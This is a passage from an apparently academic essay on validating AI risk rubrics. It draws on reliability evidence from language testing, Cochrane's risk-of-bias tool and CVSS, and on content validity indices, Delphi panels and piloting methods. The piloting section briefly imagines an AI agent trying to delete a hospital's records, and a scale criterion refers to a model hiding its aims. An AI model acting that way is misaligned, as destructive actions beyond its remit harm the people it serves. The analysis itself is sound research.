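Berger's experts had used more than one method to construct their scales, so "armchair" doesn't describe them exactly. Mixing methods is common. Knoch, Deygers and Khamboonruang (2021) reviewed 36 studies in *Revisiting rating scale development for rater-mediated language performance assessments* and found the division of scales into intuition-based and data-based too simple. They recommend that designers choose their sources based on the test's purpose, the policies that govern it and the intended use of the scores. For an AI risk rubric, asking which parts rest on evidence is probably more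 useful than asking whether the whole rubric is a priori.

### The Cochrane risk-of-bias tool

Medical researchers combine the trials of a treatment in systematic reviews, and a badly run trial can distort the result. In 2008 Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, released a tool for judging how likely each trial is to be biased. Reviewers read the trial's published report and rate the risk as low, high or unclear in six domains, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. The tool's developers chose the domains from theory and from evidence about which flaws affect results, so they had more evidence to work from than GovAI did. They could not tell from that evidence whether different reviewers would interpret the wording in the same way.

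Raters using the same expert-written scale often disagreed. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers rated 109 physical therapy trials without seeing the Cochrane reviewers' published ratings. Agreement between the two sets of ratings on overall risk of bias was about what chance alone would produce (kappa = 0.02). The median kappa for the separate domains was 0.19. Agreement was lowest for "other bias" (−0.04), a label that gives reviewers almost no guidance on what to look for. It was highest for sequence generation (0.62), the method a trial uses to randomize the order in which it assigns patients to treatments. This is a definite procedure that a report can describe.

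Other comparisons found higher but equally uneven agreement. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares the ratings that different reviews gave to the same trials. Kappa was 0.82 for allocation concealment (hiding the next patient's treatment from the staff who enrol patients) but −0.04 for the blinding of participants and personnel. Even when reviewers agree fairly well, they may not be following the rules. *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* found that judgements in that domain often departed from Cochrane's handbook, although some reviewers may have had good, unrecorded reasons.

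Cochrane also surveyed the tool's users. *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing the risk of bias* reports that, for each domain, at least 44% of respondents had difficulty. Another team had found better agreement when reviewers used guidance written for their own review, which suggested the tool might not need new wording.

*Effect of standardized training on the reliability* (Da Costa, Beckett and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea in a small randomised experiment. Four doctoral students who had never used the tool heard a one-hour lecture. Two of them also received detailed decision rules for trials on knee osteoarthritis, practised on ten articles and discussed their ratings with an experienced rater, which took about eight hours in all. Each pair then rated 56 trials, and two experienced raters supplied reference ratings.

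| Training | Kappa within the pair | Kappa between the pair and the experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture and optional reading | 0 to 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.81 |
| Decision rules and practice | 0.93 to 1 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The ranges cover the domains that da Costa and colleagues studied. The training greatly increased agreement within the pair, without any change to the tool's wording. It increased agreement with the experienced raters less, and that improvement was statistically significant in only two domains. The two trained students agreed perfectly with each other on whether the people measuring the outcomes knew who had received which treatment, but their kappa with the experienced raters on that question was only 0.41.

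Even the agreement with the experienced raters may overstate how well the training worked. One of the two raters had taught the trained students, and both used the same decision rules, so the students partly learned to match their teacher. Each group also had only two students, so two people who happened to judge alike could have produced much of the difference. The experiment left out selective reporting, where researchers publish only some of their outcomes, because the students would have needed trial protocols, most of which were unavailable. In the earlier studies summarised in the da Costa team's protocol for the experiment, this domain had the lowest agreement, with a kappa of 0.13.

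The 2019 revision of Cochrane's tool, RoB 2, applies to one outcome of a trial at a time instead of the whole trial. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* explains that reviewers answer several "signalling" questions in each domain, and an algorithm suggests a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The questions somewhat resemble the boundary questions of language testing, and one aim was to make the ratings more reliable.

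RoB 2 does not seem to have solved the problem. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of Cochrane reviewers with ChatGPT, cites a study by Minozzi and colleagues in which agreement on the overall RoB 2 judgement was only "slight", which usually means a kappa of 0.20 or less. Agreement on individual domains ranged from slight to moderate. Another team found that applying the tool took an average of almost six hours of staff time per study. These studies did not have the same reviewers rate the same trials with both versions, so they can't show whether RoB 2 is any better than its predecessor.

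Some teams report much higher figures. *Effects of movement behaviors on preschoolers' cognition* reports a kappa of 0.78 among its reviewers with RoB 2. But agreement within one team is weak evidence of agreement between teams, as the training experiment showed. This team also rated each study as "low", "high" or "unclear", which are the old tool's categories, so it is doubtful that they used the new wording as intended. Other researchers tried to check whether 208 published reviews had followed the RoB 2 guidance and couldn't tell for 34% of them, in some cases because the reviewers had used the old tool.

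The original tool's ratings were still useful despite low agreement. Hartling and colleagues found that trials with a high risk of bias reported more exaggerated treatment effects than trials with a low risk, as the ratings ought to show. Averages over many trials can reveal a real pattern even if any one rating is unreliable. Such averages can help show whether biased trials mislead medicine in general, but they can't confirm that a D given to one company's framework is correct.

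### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Security teams usually can't fix every flaw in their software at once, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide what to fix first. A scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw. The questions, called "metrics," include whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether a user has to do something for the attack to succeed, and how much the attack would harm the confidentiality of data. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more counts as critical. According to the official specification, the score is not supposed to depend on who assigns it.

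In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of flaw with version 3.1 and found inconsistent answers on three of the metrics. Nine months later, 59 of the users scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings from their own earlier ones. The share of ratings that changed may be much lower. Each person scored about four flaws, so if the 68% counts everyone who changed at least one rating, a 25% chance of changing each rating would produce it (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68). Still, a company that patches critical flaws first could end up with a different list after nine months, even if the same analyst scored the flaws again with no new information.

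Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi that had similar results. In that survey, 38% of users' evaluations under CVSS version 2 gave a flaw a different severity level from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. The database scores aren't necessarily right, so the figure measures disagreement rather than error.

More guidance would probably help CVSS users less than it helped users of the Cochrane tool. About 30% of the CVSS users had never read its documents, so better documents would not help them unless someone made them read them. Wunder and colleagues also found that correct scoring depended more on features of CVSS itself, such as problematic metrics, than on the user's work experience or knowledge of the documents. Some metrics are hard to apply. In a preliminary survey of 18 experienced users, seven mentioned that it is difficult to decide whether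 an attack comes from the wider network or only from an adjacent one.

Eight of the 18 also had trouble with "scope", which records whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. Scope was not in version 2, but Holm and Afridi had suggested adding information about it, and version 3.0 did. When Allodi and colleagues later tested raters on version 3.0, they left scope out because even the system's designers disagreed about how to score it.

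Other criticisms of CVSS would apply even if raters agreed perfectly. Spring and colleagues argue that its formula has neither an empirical nor a theoretical justification. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, did use a list of 100 vulnerabilities to develop the formula. But examples alone don't show why an answer of "high" should add a particular number of points, or that the step from 5 to 7 is as serious as the step from 7 to 9. Spring and colleagues also object that the metrics ignore consequences for human life. A flaw in a medical device could kill a patient, but the impact metrics cover only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system.

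Gallon studied the scores of about 40,000 flaws published between 1999 and 2009 and found that most were rated medium severity, which makes it hard to decide what to fix first. A rubric's author can't easily foresee this weakness, because it depends on how real cases are distributed across the levels.

The CVSS base score, the part of CVSS that most people use, isn't designed to show how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. It covers only properties that stay constant over time and across users, so it doesn't rise when attackers start using a flaw. FIRST says the score measures severity, not risk, yet Spring and colleagues found companies using it as a risk rating. Other researchers have built models to predict exploitation, one of which uses Twitter posts. Exploitation records are therefore a good test of whether a company should rely on the base score alone to decide what to patch, though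 a poor test of whether the score measures severity.

In a survey by Wunder and colleagues, 80% of users found CVSS useful, although 85% found it inconsistent. A common vocabulary for describing flaws may be worth having even when people apply it differently.

### What guidance could mend and what needed new wording

Rater guidance worked best where the wording left open a choice that a rule could settle. In the Cochrane experiment, a set of decision rules and a day's practice almost eliminated disagreement within a pair of raters. But those rules covered trials on one condition, and another team could write different ones. Upshur and Turner summarise research on language raters which found that training made individual raters more consistent but not equally strict, and that its effects may fade soon afterwards. A governance institute that grades frameworks once a year would probably have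 to retrain its raters each time.

Guidance can't put levels in the right order, create differences that the cases don't have, or add a missing criterion. Berger had to remove or reword fragments, and Dawson would have needed fewer levels for some components. CVSS would need another metric, or a separate instrument, to account for deaths. New wording doesn't guarantee improvement either, as scope and RoB 2 show. Knoch's new scale is the clearest success. She had 601 essays to work from, and a direct comparison showed that her scale was better than the old one in most respects.

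No such comparison has been possible for most AI risk rubrics, and the three fields resemble them only in part.

| Scales | What the rater judges | Cases in one study | Closest AI risk rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELNA and the Austrian scales | An essay or a recorded performance | 601 essays; 153 performances | Rubrics for a model's behaviour |
| Cochrane tool | A published report of a finished trial | 109 trials | Rubrics for company frameworks |
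| CVSS | A description of a software flaw | About 40,000 flaws | Severity and capability scales |

Behaviour rubrics are closest to the language tests because researchers can produce more cases when they need them. The similarity ends at the upper levels, because researchers can record excellent speakers but can't safely collect examples of an AI system causing a catastrophe. Experts could still sort the descriptors for those levels, since sorting needs no cases, but as Berger warned, this would show only whether they share the same beliefs.

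The Cochrane tool is the closest parallel to the GovAI rubric. In both cases the rater judges conduct from a document that may leave out relevant information. The experienced raters in da Costa's experiment rated the risk from allocation concealment "unclear" in 75% of the trials. GovAI's grades have no such option, so a rater who finds nothing in a framework about stress testing has to decide whether to give a low grade for the omission, and two raters could easily decide differently. Conduct is also harder to infer from a framework than from a trial report, because a trial report describes finished work while much of a framework consists of promises.

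Like the severity and capability scales, CVSS turns a description into a level of danger that people use to set priorities. Critics object that its numbers are unjustified, and this objection applies at least as strongly to a scale that equates deaths with sums of money. But a software flaw already exists when someone scores it, and a tester can often try the attack on a copy of the program, whereas an AI capability threshold may describe something no system can yet do.

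All three fields had plenty of cases soon after their scales came into use, and researchers needed those cases to find many of these faults. The dozen existing company frameworks would allow a rough check of whether raters agree, like the Cochrane studies but less precise. They are far too few for an analysis like Berger's, which used thousands of judgements, or for showing how grades spread over the scale, as Gallon did for software flaws.

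## Expert review of a rubric's content

Content evidence is the only kind of evidence that experts can supply without graded cases. They need only the rubric's wording and a definition of the construct to judge whether the criteria and descriptors cover that construct and nothing else.

### How a review works

A review starts with a written definition of the construct. For a rubric that measures outside scrutiny of an AI company, the definition has to specify whether a consultant paid by the company counts as an outsider.

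The organiser then recruits experts who did not write the rubric. Some projects skip this step, including *HelpBench* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give on privacy, safety and security. The researcher who developed each rubric used it to score one response, then discussed the scores with a second researcher until they agreed. A teammate can catch mistakes this way, but is less likely than an outsider to ask whether a criterion belongs in the rubric.

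Each expert then independently rates every item, which in a rubric can be a criterion, an indicator or a level descriptor. The organiser counts the approvals and records the objections, which show what to fix. *Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (2026) describes a thorough way to do this. Four experts reviewed 43 questionnaire items in interviews that the researchers recorded and transcribed. However, the researchers also collected the ratings during the interviews, and it can be awkward to call an item irrelevant in front of someone who worked on it. Collecting the ratings before the interviews would avoid this.

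### The content validity indices

The item-level content validity index (I-CVI) is the share of experts who approve an item:

I-CVI = experts who approve the item ÷ all experts

Experts often rate relevance from 1 to 4, and researchers count a 3 or a 4 as approval. The 13 experts in *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire* used this scale, with 3 meaning "somewhat relevant" and 4 "highly relevant". An item that every expert rates somewhat relevant therefore gets the same perfect index as one that every expert rates highly relevant.

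Two further indices cover a whole rubric or one part of it. The first is an average, and the second measures universal agreement:

S-CVI/Ave = sum of the I-CVIs ÷ number of items

S-CVI/UA = items that every expert approves ÷ number of items

According to *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, an average of 0.90 indicates excellent content validity, and researchers generally accept 0.80 for universal agreement. *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility* notes that universal agreement is harder to reach with a larger panel. If each expert independently approves a sound item 95% of the time, all six experts on a panel will approve it 74% of the time, compared with 51% for a panel of 13.

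For single items, researchers usually require an I-CVI of at least 0.78 or 0.80. With six experts, both thresholds require at least five approvals, because 5/6 is 0.83 and 4/6 is 0.67. If each expert voted by coin toss, there would be 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sets of votes. Six of them contain exactly five approvals and one contains six, so an item would pass with a probability of 7/64, or about 11%. With 13 experts, an item needs 11 approvals, and the probability drops to about 1%.

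Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, judged the index useful but objected that it makes no allowance for chance. They proposed converting each I-CVI into a modified kappa:

modified kappa = (I-CVI − P) ÷ (1 − P)

Here P is the probability that coin-tossers would produce exactly that number of approvals. The results for six experts are as follows.

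| Approvals | I-CVI | P | Modified kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1/64 = 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 6/64 = 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 15/64 = 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 20/64 = 0.31 | 0.27 |

Researchers commonly read 0.74 or more as excellent, so five approvals out of six still look good after the correction.

Experts are more likely to approve nearly everything, out of politeness or because every item sounds sensible, than to choose at random. If each of six experts approved 90% of items whatever the content, an item would pass 89% of the time, and the average index would be about 0.90, which counts as excellent. The modified kappa does not correct for this leniency.

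### A rubric for chatbots in crisis conversations

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied these indices to an AI risk rubric in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The rubric grades simulated conversations between a chatbot and a person in suicidal crisis. It has 24 definitions: five levels of risk to the user, three levels of how well the chatbot recognises that risk, and 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour (nine harmful and seven protective). Six experts said whether they agreed with each definition.

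The average index was 0.90 for the risk levels, 0.94 for recognition and 0.95 for behaviour, and 22 of the 24 definitions reached 0.80. Six lenient experts of the kind just described would have passed about 21, so the totals can't show how critically these six read the definitions. The result for the risk levels was also close, since the experts gave 27 of 30 possible approvals and one fewer would have lowered the average to 0.87. The published figures imply that only three of the five levels had all six experts' approval, which makes universal agreement 0.60.

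Two definitions fell short, with four approvals each (66.7%). One was "Early Signs", the level between no risk and suicidal thoughts. Liao and colleagues say the reviewers disagreed because the boundary between ordinary distress and an early warning is itself unclear. The disagreement probably had little effect on their results, because all the simulated users had suicidal thoughts or plans.

The other was "substituting professional care". In conversations about suicidal plans, this behaviour made up about 30% of the harmful behaviour that the language-model rater found in companion apps, which are chatbots designed for relationships. Companion apps showed about 3.5 times as much harmful behaviour as general-purpose chatbots in those conversations, and leaving out the disputed category only lowers this to 3.4. Anyone who keeps a disputed criterion in a rubric can run the same check.

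Liao and colleagues revised the rubric after the experts gave feedback, so the indices apply only to the earlier wording, and the new definitions would need a new vote.

The panel's make-up also affects how to interpret the votes. Three of the six experts belonged to the Singapore Computer Society's chapter on AI ethics and governance. Of the five who agreed to be named, one was listed as a counselling psychologist. Practitioners from suicide-prevention and mental health services gave a separate clinical review. The index counts every vote equally, although clinicians' objections should probably carry more weight on a clinical boundary. If two clinicians had objected to "Early Signs" and four AI specialists had approved it, the result would still have been 66.7%.

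### Delphi panels

Experts who vote alone can't correct one another's misunderstandings. When they meet in person, they may defer to the most prominent member of the group. A Delphi panel is meant to avoid both problems by having members answer anonymously and read one another's reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that this reduces conformity and the influence of status. It may not remove them, because panellists in a small field may recognise a famous researcher's argument even without a name on it, and people who are unsure may move towards the majority.

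Suppose three of six experts approve a criterion in the first round, for an I-CVI of 0.50. Two others then read a persuasive comment and change their votes, which raises the index to 0.83. The second figure is better if the comment cleared up a misreading, but if the two merely deferred to someone they recognised, the increase adds no information about the criterion. The coin-toss correction doesn't help, because it assumes that the votes are independent. Some Delphi studies do use content validity indices and the modified kappa, including *Creation and Validation of the Major Pediatric Mitochondrial Cytopathies Minimum Data Set*. For a risk rubric, it would be sensible to publish the indices from both the first and last rounds.

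Consensus can also be a loose standard. The 272 experts in the AI study rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, and the organisers counted a consensus when 90% of ratings were within one point of the median. On a five-point scale, ratings of 2 and 4 could both count towards a consensus on 3. Even by this standard, the experts reached consensus on only 14% of the ratings with a median of "moderately vulnerable", compared with 81% for "extremely vulnerable". If the same holds for risk rubrics, the middle levels will need the most careful descriptors.

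### Criteria borrowed from other fields

Rubric writers who have no cases often borrow criteria from a field that has them. Liao and colleagues drew on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess risk, and sorted the protective behaviours by the five steps of a mental health first-aid course. Stelling and colleagues likewise borrowed from risk management in other safety-critical industries when writing their criteria for company frameworks.

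Experience in the original field supports a borrowed criterion only if the criterion works for the same reason in the new setting. A first-aid course assumes a human helper, who can stay with the person until someone else arrives, while a chatbot can only continue the conversation. A criterion about outside audits may assume that someone can act on a bad result. Without mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, a company could fail its audit and change nothing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that other dangerous industries have these mechanisms, and that comparable ones for AI are only beginning to develop or don't exist.

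The organisers of the same study adapted their severity scale from existing work on AI harms, and it did not quite fit. None of its ten areas of harm included harm to AI systems, which was one of the risks the experts had to rate, so the organisers told them to adapt the entry on human and civil rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of how serious the risk was. Someone who saw only the numbers could have mistaken them for judgements of severity. The organisers also acknowledged that examples at the same level might not be equally bad. For instance, permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million required for the top level.

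A crosswalk can help find such gaps. The reviewer lists the requirements of an established standard and matches each one to a criterion in the rubric. A requirement with no match may point to a missing criterion, but a crosswalk can't find anything that the standard leaves out. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, had five language models compare pairs of AI safety policy documents in a similar way, using 15 fixed categories of activity. The models scored the documents' similarity in each category from 0 to 5, and the scores varied substantially between models. On two pairs that three researchers also scored, the models differed from the researchers by one to two points on average. People should therefore do the matching themselves or check it closely.

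### A taxonomy of rubric failures

Experts can review a rubric more systematically if they have a list of faults to look for. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) compiled such a list, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), for rubrics that grade the work of AI systems. Three experts produced 255 reviews of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. In the first of four rounds, the experts criticised the rubrics without any set categories. A language model grouped their comments into candidate failures, which the experts revised. In later rounds they applied the draft list, criticised it and added what was missing, until they found no new kinds of failure in new rubrics.

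The full definitions fall under three headings.

| Heading | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective wording; facts to verify without an answer or procedure; several requirements in one criterion |
| Content validity | Missing criteria; criteria that grade the wrong thing or are needlessly strict; weights that don't reflect importance |
| Consequential validity | Criteria that a response can satisfy superficially; duplicate criteria |

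A shorter version in the same paper puts the last group under content validity, which leaves two headings. The same three experts helped write the list and decided when it was complete, so their final agreement is weak evidence that other people would label a rubric's faults the same way.

Aich and colleagues then deliberately damaged 60 human-written rubrics and checked which statistics changed. One of these was the content validity ratio, an older relative of the I-CVI that uses votes on whether a criterion is essential:

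content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

The content validity ratio runs from −1 to 1. The average ratio dropped sharply when the researchers rewrote half of a rubric's criteria so that a response could satisfy them superficially, but it held steady when they deleted half of the criteria, because the panel votes only on the criteria that are there. The I-CVI has the same limitation, so a rubric could have a perfect index and still omit the most important danger.

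Another statistic, the relevance of the criteria to the task, rose when the researchers merged separate criteria into one. A merged criterion covers more of the task, but it is harder to grade because a response may meet only part of it. Aiming for high relevance ratings could therefore make a rubric worse.

Aich and colleagues could compare the weights in 48 of the original, undamaged rubrics with the panel's votes. In ten of them, the human authors had tended to give more weight to criteria that the panel considered less essential. The panel consisted of five expert personas played by a language model, so the result shows that human experts and a language model disagreed about what mattered, and either could have been wrong. This part of the study used only human-written rubrics, so it can't show whether machine-written ones have better weights. The paper does cite other research in which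 machine-written rubrics diverged from human-written ones.

Language models also had trouble finding the faults directly. One model read the rubrics and named the right fault, or correctly found none, 57% of the time. It recognised undamaged rubrics as sound in only 18% of cases, so a developer who relied on it would investigate many faults that did not exist. A simple statistical classifier identified the type of damage 75% of the time, but it used the differences between each rubric's statistics and those of the undamaged original, and an a priori rubric has no such original.

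### When all the experts are wrong

Experts who have never seen a case may all make the same mistake, and a high index would then make that mistake look credible. Suppose each of six experts has a 20% chance of approving a criterion that has nothing to do with safety. If their errors are independent, at least five will approve it only about 0.16% of the time. If all six learned the subject from the same source, which has a 20% chance of being wrong on this point, at least five will approve it 20% of the time, or 125 times as often.

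Recruiting reviewers through personal contacts makes them more likely to share the same mistakes. The seven experts who reviewed *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) came from its developers' professional network. Each had published on value alignment or on developing scales, but two did not rate themselves as experts in either. Using five personas from one language model as reviewers is an extreme case, because their answers draw on almost entirely the same knowledge.

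The objection is weaker for faults in wording, such as the duplicate definition in GovAI's table, which reviewers can spot without a case. The objection is much stronger for assumptions about cause and effect, such as whether outside audits make an AI company safer. Experts can agree on such an assumption because they have all read the same arguments, and their agreement adds little evidence beyond those arguments.

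To reduce the risk, experts could write down what the rubric should cover before they see it, which gives them a chance to notice a missing criterion. The organiser could also mix in plausible but wrong criteria, as Aich and colleagues did in their automated tests. If the experts approve these about as often as the real ones, their approval is weak evidence that the real criteria are sound.

Reviewers should not know who wrote the rubric, since they may be lenient with a respected institute. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), which compared human and AI analyses of patient interviews, used two inside experts who knew that AI was involved and two outside experts who did not. The two pairs had similar professional backgrounds, which makes sense for studying the effect of blinding, but a panel meant to catch shared mistakes should have varied backgrounds.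 A panel reviewing company frameworks might include an accident investigator, an auditor and a former employee of an AI company, and publish its votes by profession.

At least one reviewer should try to describe a company that would earn top grades and still be dangerous. RIFT includes a similar test of whether a poor response could easily get full marks. If the reviewer can describe such a company, the rubric has a fault, even if every other expert approved every item. A failed attempt doesn't rule out a fault, because there may be one that nobody on the panel could imagine.

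## Piloting on real, historical and constructed cases

A pilot is a trial use of a rubric, meant to find faults before any scores count. Trying to score a case may reveal faults that expert reviewers did not foresee. The organisers ask raters to score a few cases, look for places where the wording misled the raters, and may then change the wording, which would stay fixed in a validation study.

### Keeping some cases untouched

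A rubric revised after a pilot needs to be tested on fresh cases, just as a data-derived rubric does. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a common approach. Its researchers extracted answers twice from every incident and from a sample of evaluations, tightened their codebook where the answers differed, and then recoded the evaluations that mattered most to their results. This probably improved their data, but it can't show how well the tightened codebook would work on a new incident.

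The usual remedy is to split the cases into a development set, which the rubric's authors may study freely, and a test set, which they leave untouched until the wording is final. Khamboonruang (2022), in *Building an Initial Validity Argument for Binary and Analytic Rating Scales*, did this for two scales that grade paragraphs by Thai university students. Three teachers, including Khamboonruang, discussed an existing scale using three paragraphs, then tried drafts of the new scales on three more. The test used 51 new paragraphs and three raters. Two of the raters had not helped to develop the scales, but the third was Khamboonruang, who had written them and explained the criteria to the others. Teachers who had only the printed scales might agree less.

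Related cases have to stay on the same side of the split. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice errors in medical notes. Many notes came from the same consultation as other notes, so they divided the material by consultation and set aside 151 pairs of notes from 47 consultations before tuning the models' instructions. For a rubric that grades AI companies, all versions of one company's framework should go into the same set.

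Organisers who wanted to test the GovAI rubric exactly as published could use all twelve company frameworks, apart from any needed to train raters. If they wanted to repair the rubric first, they would need to split the frameworks, perhaps using four for the pilot, which would leave only eight for the test.

### Where to find cases

When real cases are scarce, a pilot can use near misses, historical analogues, milder incidents and constructed scenarios. A near miss is an event that would have caused serious harm but for luck or a late intervention. For example, an AI agent might try to delete a hospital's records and fail because its password had expired. Raters have to decide whether to score what happened or what could have happened, and their scores will probably split if the rubric's descriptors don't settle this. A near miss also can't show how bad the harm would have been, so raters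 have to imagine it.

Historical analogues are real events that resemble the feared one but did not involve AI, such as a computer worm that spread further than its author intended. Raters can try out the upper levels of a severity scale on analogues with a known cost or death toll. They are a good test of a scale that equates deaths with sums of money, but they are little help with criteria specific to AI, such as whether a model hid its aims. Raters may also know how the event ended, which can make the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

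Milder incidents are easier to find, but they test only the lower levels. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), analysts rated 96% of incidents involving autonomous vehicles "Negligible" or "Minor", and only three "Substantial". A pilot on that collection would thoroughly test the boundary between "Negligible" and "Minor" but would provide almost no information about the higher levels, unless severe incidents differ from mild ones only in degree.

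Constructed cases can fill any level, because someone writes them for that level. Fox and colleagues built theirs by removing one fact from each of a set of accurate medical notes, after two language models had graded the fact's importance. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. In most of the others, the fact still appeared in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Anyone who constructs a case should therefore have someone else check that it contains what the writer intended. The check also changes the mix of cases, because a fact that a note mentions three times is harder to remove cleanly than one it mentions once.

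Constructed cases can also be too easy. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that turn a medical consultation into a written note. Of the notes from recorded British consultations between real doctors and actors, 43% had a confirmed error, compared with only 18% of the notes from scenarios the researchers had written themselves. The researchers had worried that the deliberate traps in their scenarios would inflate the error rate. The recordings may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the written scenarios were too easy, but it suggests that a rubric that works on written cases could work less well on recorded ones.

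### Listening to raters

Two raters can give a case the same score for different reasons. Suppose both give a company a C for external scrutiny, one because the framework names no auditor and the other because the company would pay the auditor. They are likely to disagree if the next framework they read names an unpaid auditor with no real access. Think-aloud interviews can reveal such differences. The rater scores a case while saying what they are reading, which descriptor they are considering and why they reject the level above, and the interviewer mostly reminds them to keep talking.

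The interviews show where raters reread a descriptor, skip it or replace it with a rule of their own. They are slow, so organisers usually hold only a few, which is enough to find a fault but too few to estimate how common it is. Talking may also make raters more careful than usual. A language model can write out its reasons too, but those reasons may not be what produced its score.

Even short comments can reveal a fault that scores would not. In one part of the scribe audit, a physician judged whether the audit's checkers had been right to reject ten reported omissions, but saw only part of the note for eight of them. The physician answered "cannot judge" twice, and commented on one of those answers that it depended on the rest of the note. Fox and colleagues supplied complete notes in later rounds.

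Timing how long raters spend on each item can also help. In the same audit, an outside clinician took a median of two minutes per item but almost 14 minutes on the slowest, a diagnosis missing from the note, because confirming it meant reading the whole transcript. Raters of company frameworks will often face this problem, because they can confirm a promise of stress testing from one paragraph but have to read the whole document to be sure there isn't one.

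### Cases that plainly differ

In a known-groups test, raters score cases from two groups that everyone already accepts are different, without knowing which group each case is from. If the scores don't differ, something is wrong with the rubric, the raters or the choice of groups.

The scribe audit shows how the choice of groups can spoil the test. The physician judged 21 errors that the audit's checkers had confirmed, mixed with nine that they had rejected, and called 20 of the 21 and all nine of the others genuine. The outside clinician judged a fresh set and accepted all 12 confirmed errors and all four rejected ones. Most of the rejected errors were probably real, because the checkers had rated them important but rejected them under a very strict standard. The high acceptance rate therefore may not mean that clinicians accept whatever someone flags. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that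 the sample contained no planted false errors. A few would have made the result much easier to interpret.

Pairs of cases that differ in only one respect make a sharper test. Fox and colleagues gave language models an accurate note and a copy with one error, and counted how often the flawed copy got the lower score. Across eight model setups, this happened in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%.

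Someone could run the same test on the GovAI rubric by deleting the section on outside audits from a real framework. The grade for external scrutiny should fall, and the grades for unrelated criteria should stay the same. If the unrelated grades also fell, this would suggest a halo effect. The test would be especially useful for language-model raters, since many of the flaws in a company's framework may be omissions.

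Passing a known-groups test is only modest evidence in a rubric's favour. Almost any severity scale will separate a mass-casualty attack from a typo in an email, but it may still fail to separate neighbouring levels, where most decisions are made. The groups may also differ in an irrelevant way. If the stronger frameworks in a test are also longer, the rubric will pass even if raters reward only length.

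### Whether raters use every level, in order

The simplest check on a rubric's levels is to count how often raters use each one. *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds* (Linacre, 1997) recommends at least ten scores at every level, because estimates from fewer are unstable. *Collapsing Scale Categories* (Colvin and Gorgun) says that 25 or even 100 may be necessary when raters use the levels unevenly. These minimums matter less in a pilot. *Missing and sparse data considerations* (Linacre) notes that any number of scores is useful for giving feedback to raters, and that the minimum of ten applies to conclusions about future cases.

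Counts alone don't show whether the levels work in the intended order. Researchers often check this with the many-facet Rasch model, which extends the kind of model that Berger used to place his descriptors on one scale of difficulty:

log(P_k ÷ P_(k−1)) = case level − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

The terms have the following meanings:

- P_k is the probability that a rater gives the case level k on a criterion, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the level just below.
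- Case level is how much of the property the case has, such as how harmful an incident was.
- Criterion difficulty is how hard it is for any case to get a high score on that criterion.
- Rater severity is how reluctant the rater is to give high scores. (On a scale of danger, confusingly, a "severe" rater is one who rates cases as less dangerous.)
- Step difficulty is how hard it is to move from level k−1 to level k, after allowing for everything else. Each level above the lowest has its own step.

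The logarithm is natural, and its unit is the logit. Suppose an incident has a case level of 2, the criterion difficulty and rater severity are both 0.5, and the step difficulty is 0. The right-hand side is then 1, so the rater is about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely to choose the upper of the two levels as the lower. If the rater were one logit more severe, the two levels would be equally likely.

A program estimates all these quantities together from the scores. It can distinguish a rater's leniency from the harmfulness of the incidents they scored only if the raters have cases in common, either directly or through other raters.

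An invented data set shows what can go wrong. Raters of average severity score incidents on one criterion of average difficulty, so the severity and difficulty terms are both zero. The data set has 40 scores for mild incidents (case level −2), 40 for moderate ones (case level 0) and 40 for grave ones (case level 2).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for mild incidents (−2) | 24 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
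| Scores for moderate incidents (0) | 4 | 18 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Scores for grave incidents (2) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 36 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 34 | 11 | 47 | 0 |
| Average case level | −1.7 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | none |
| Difficulty of the step into this level | none | −1.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | unknown |

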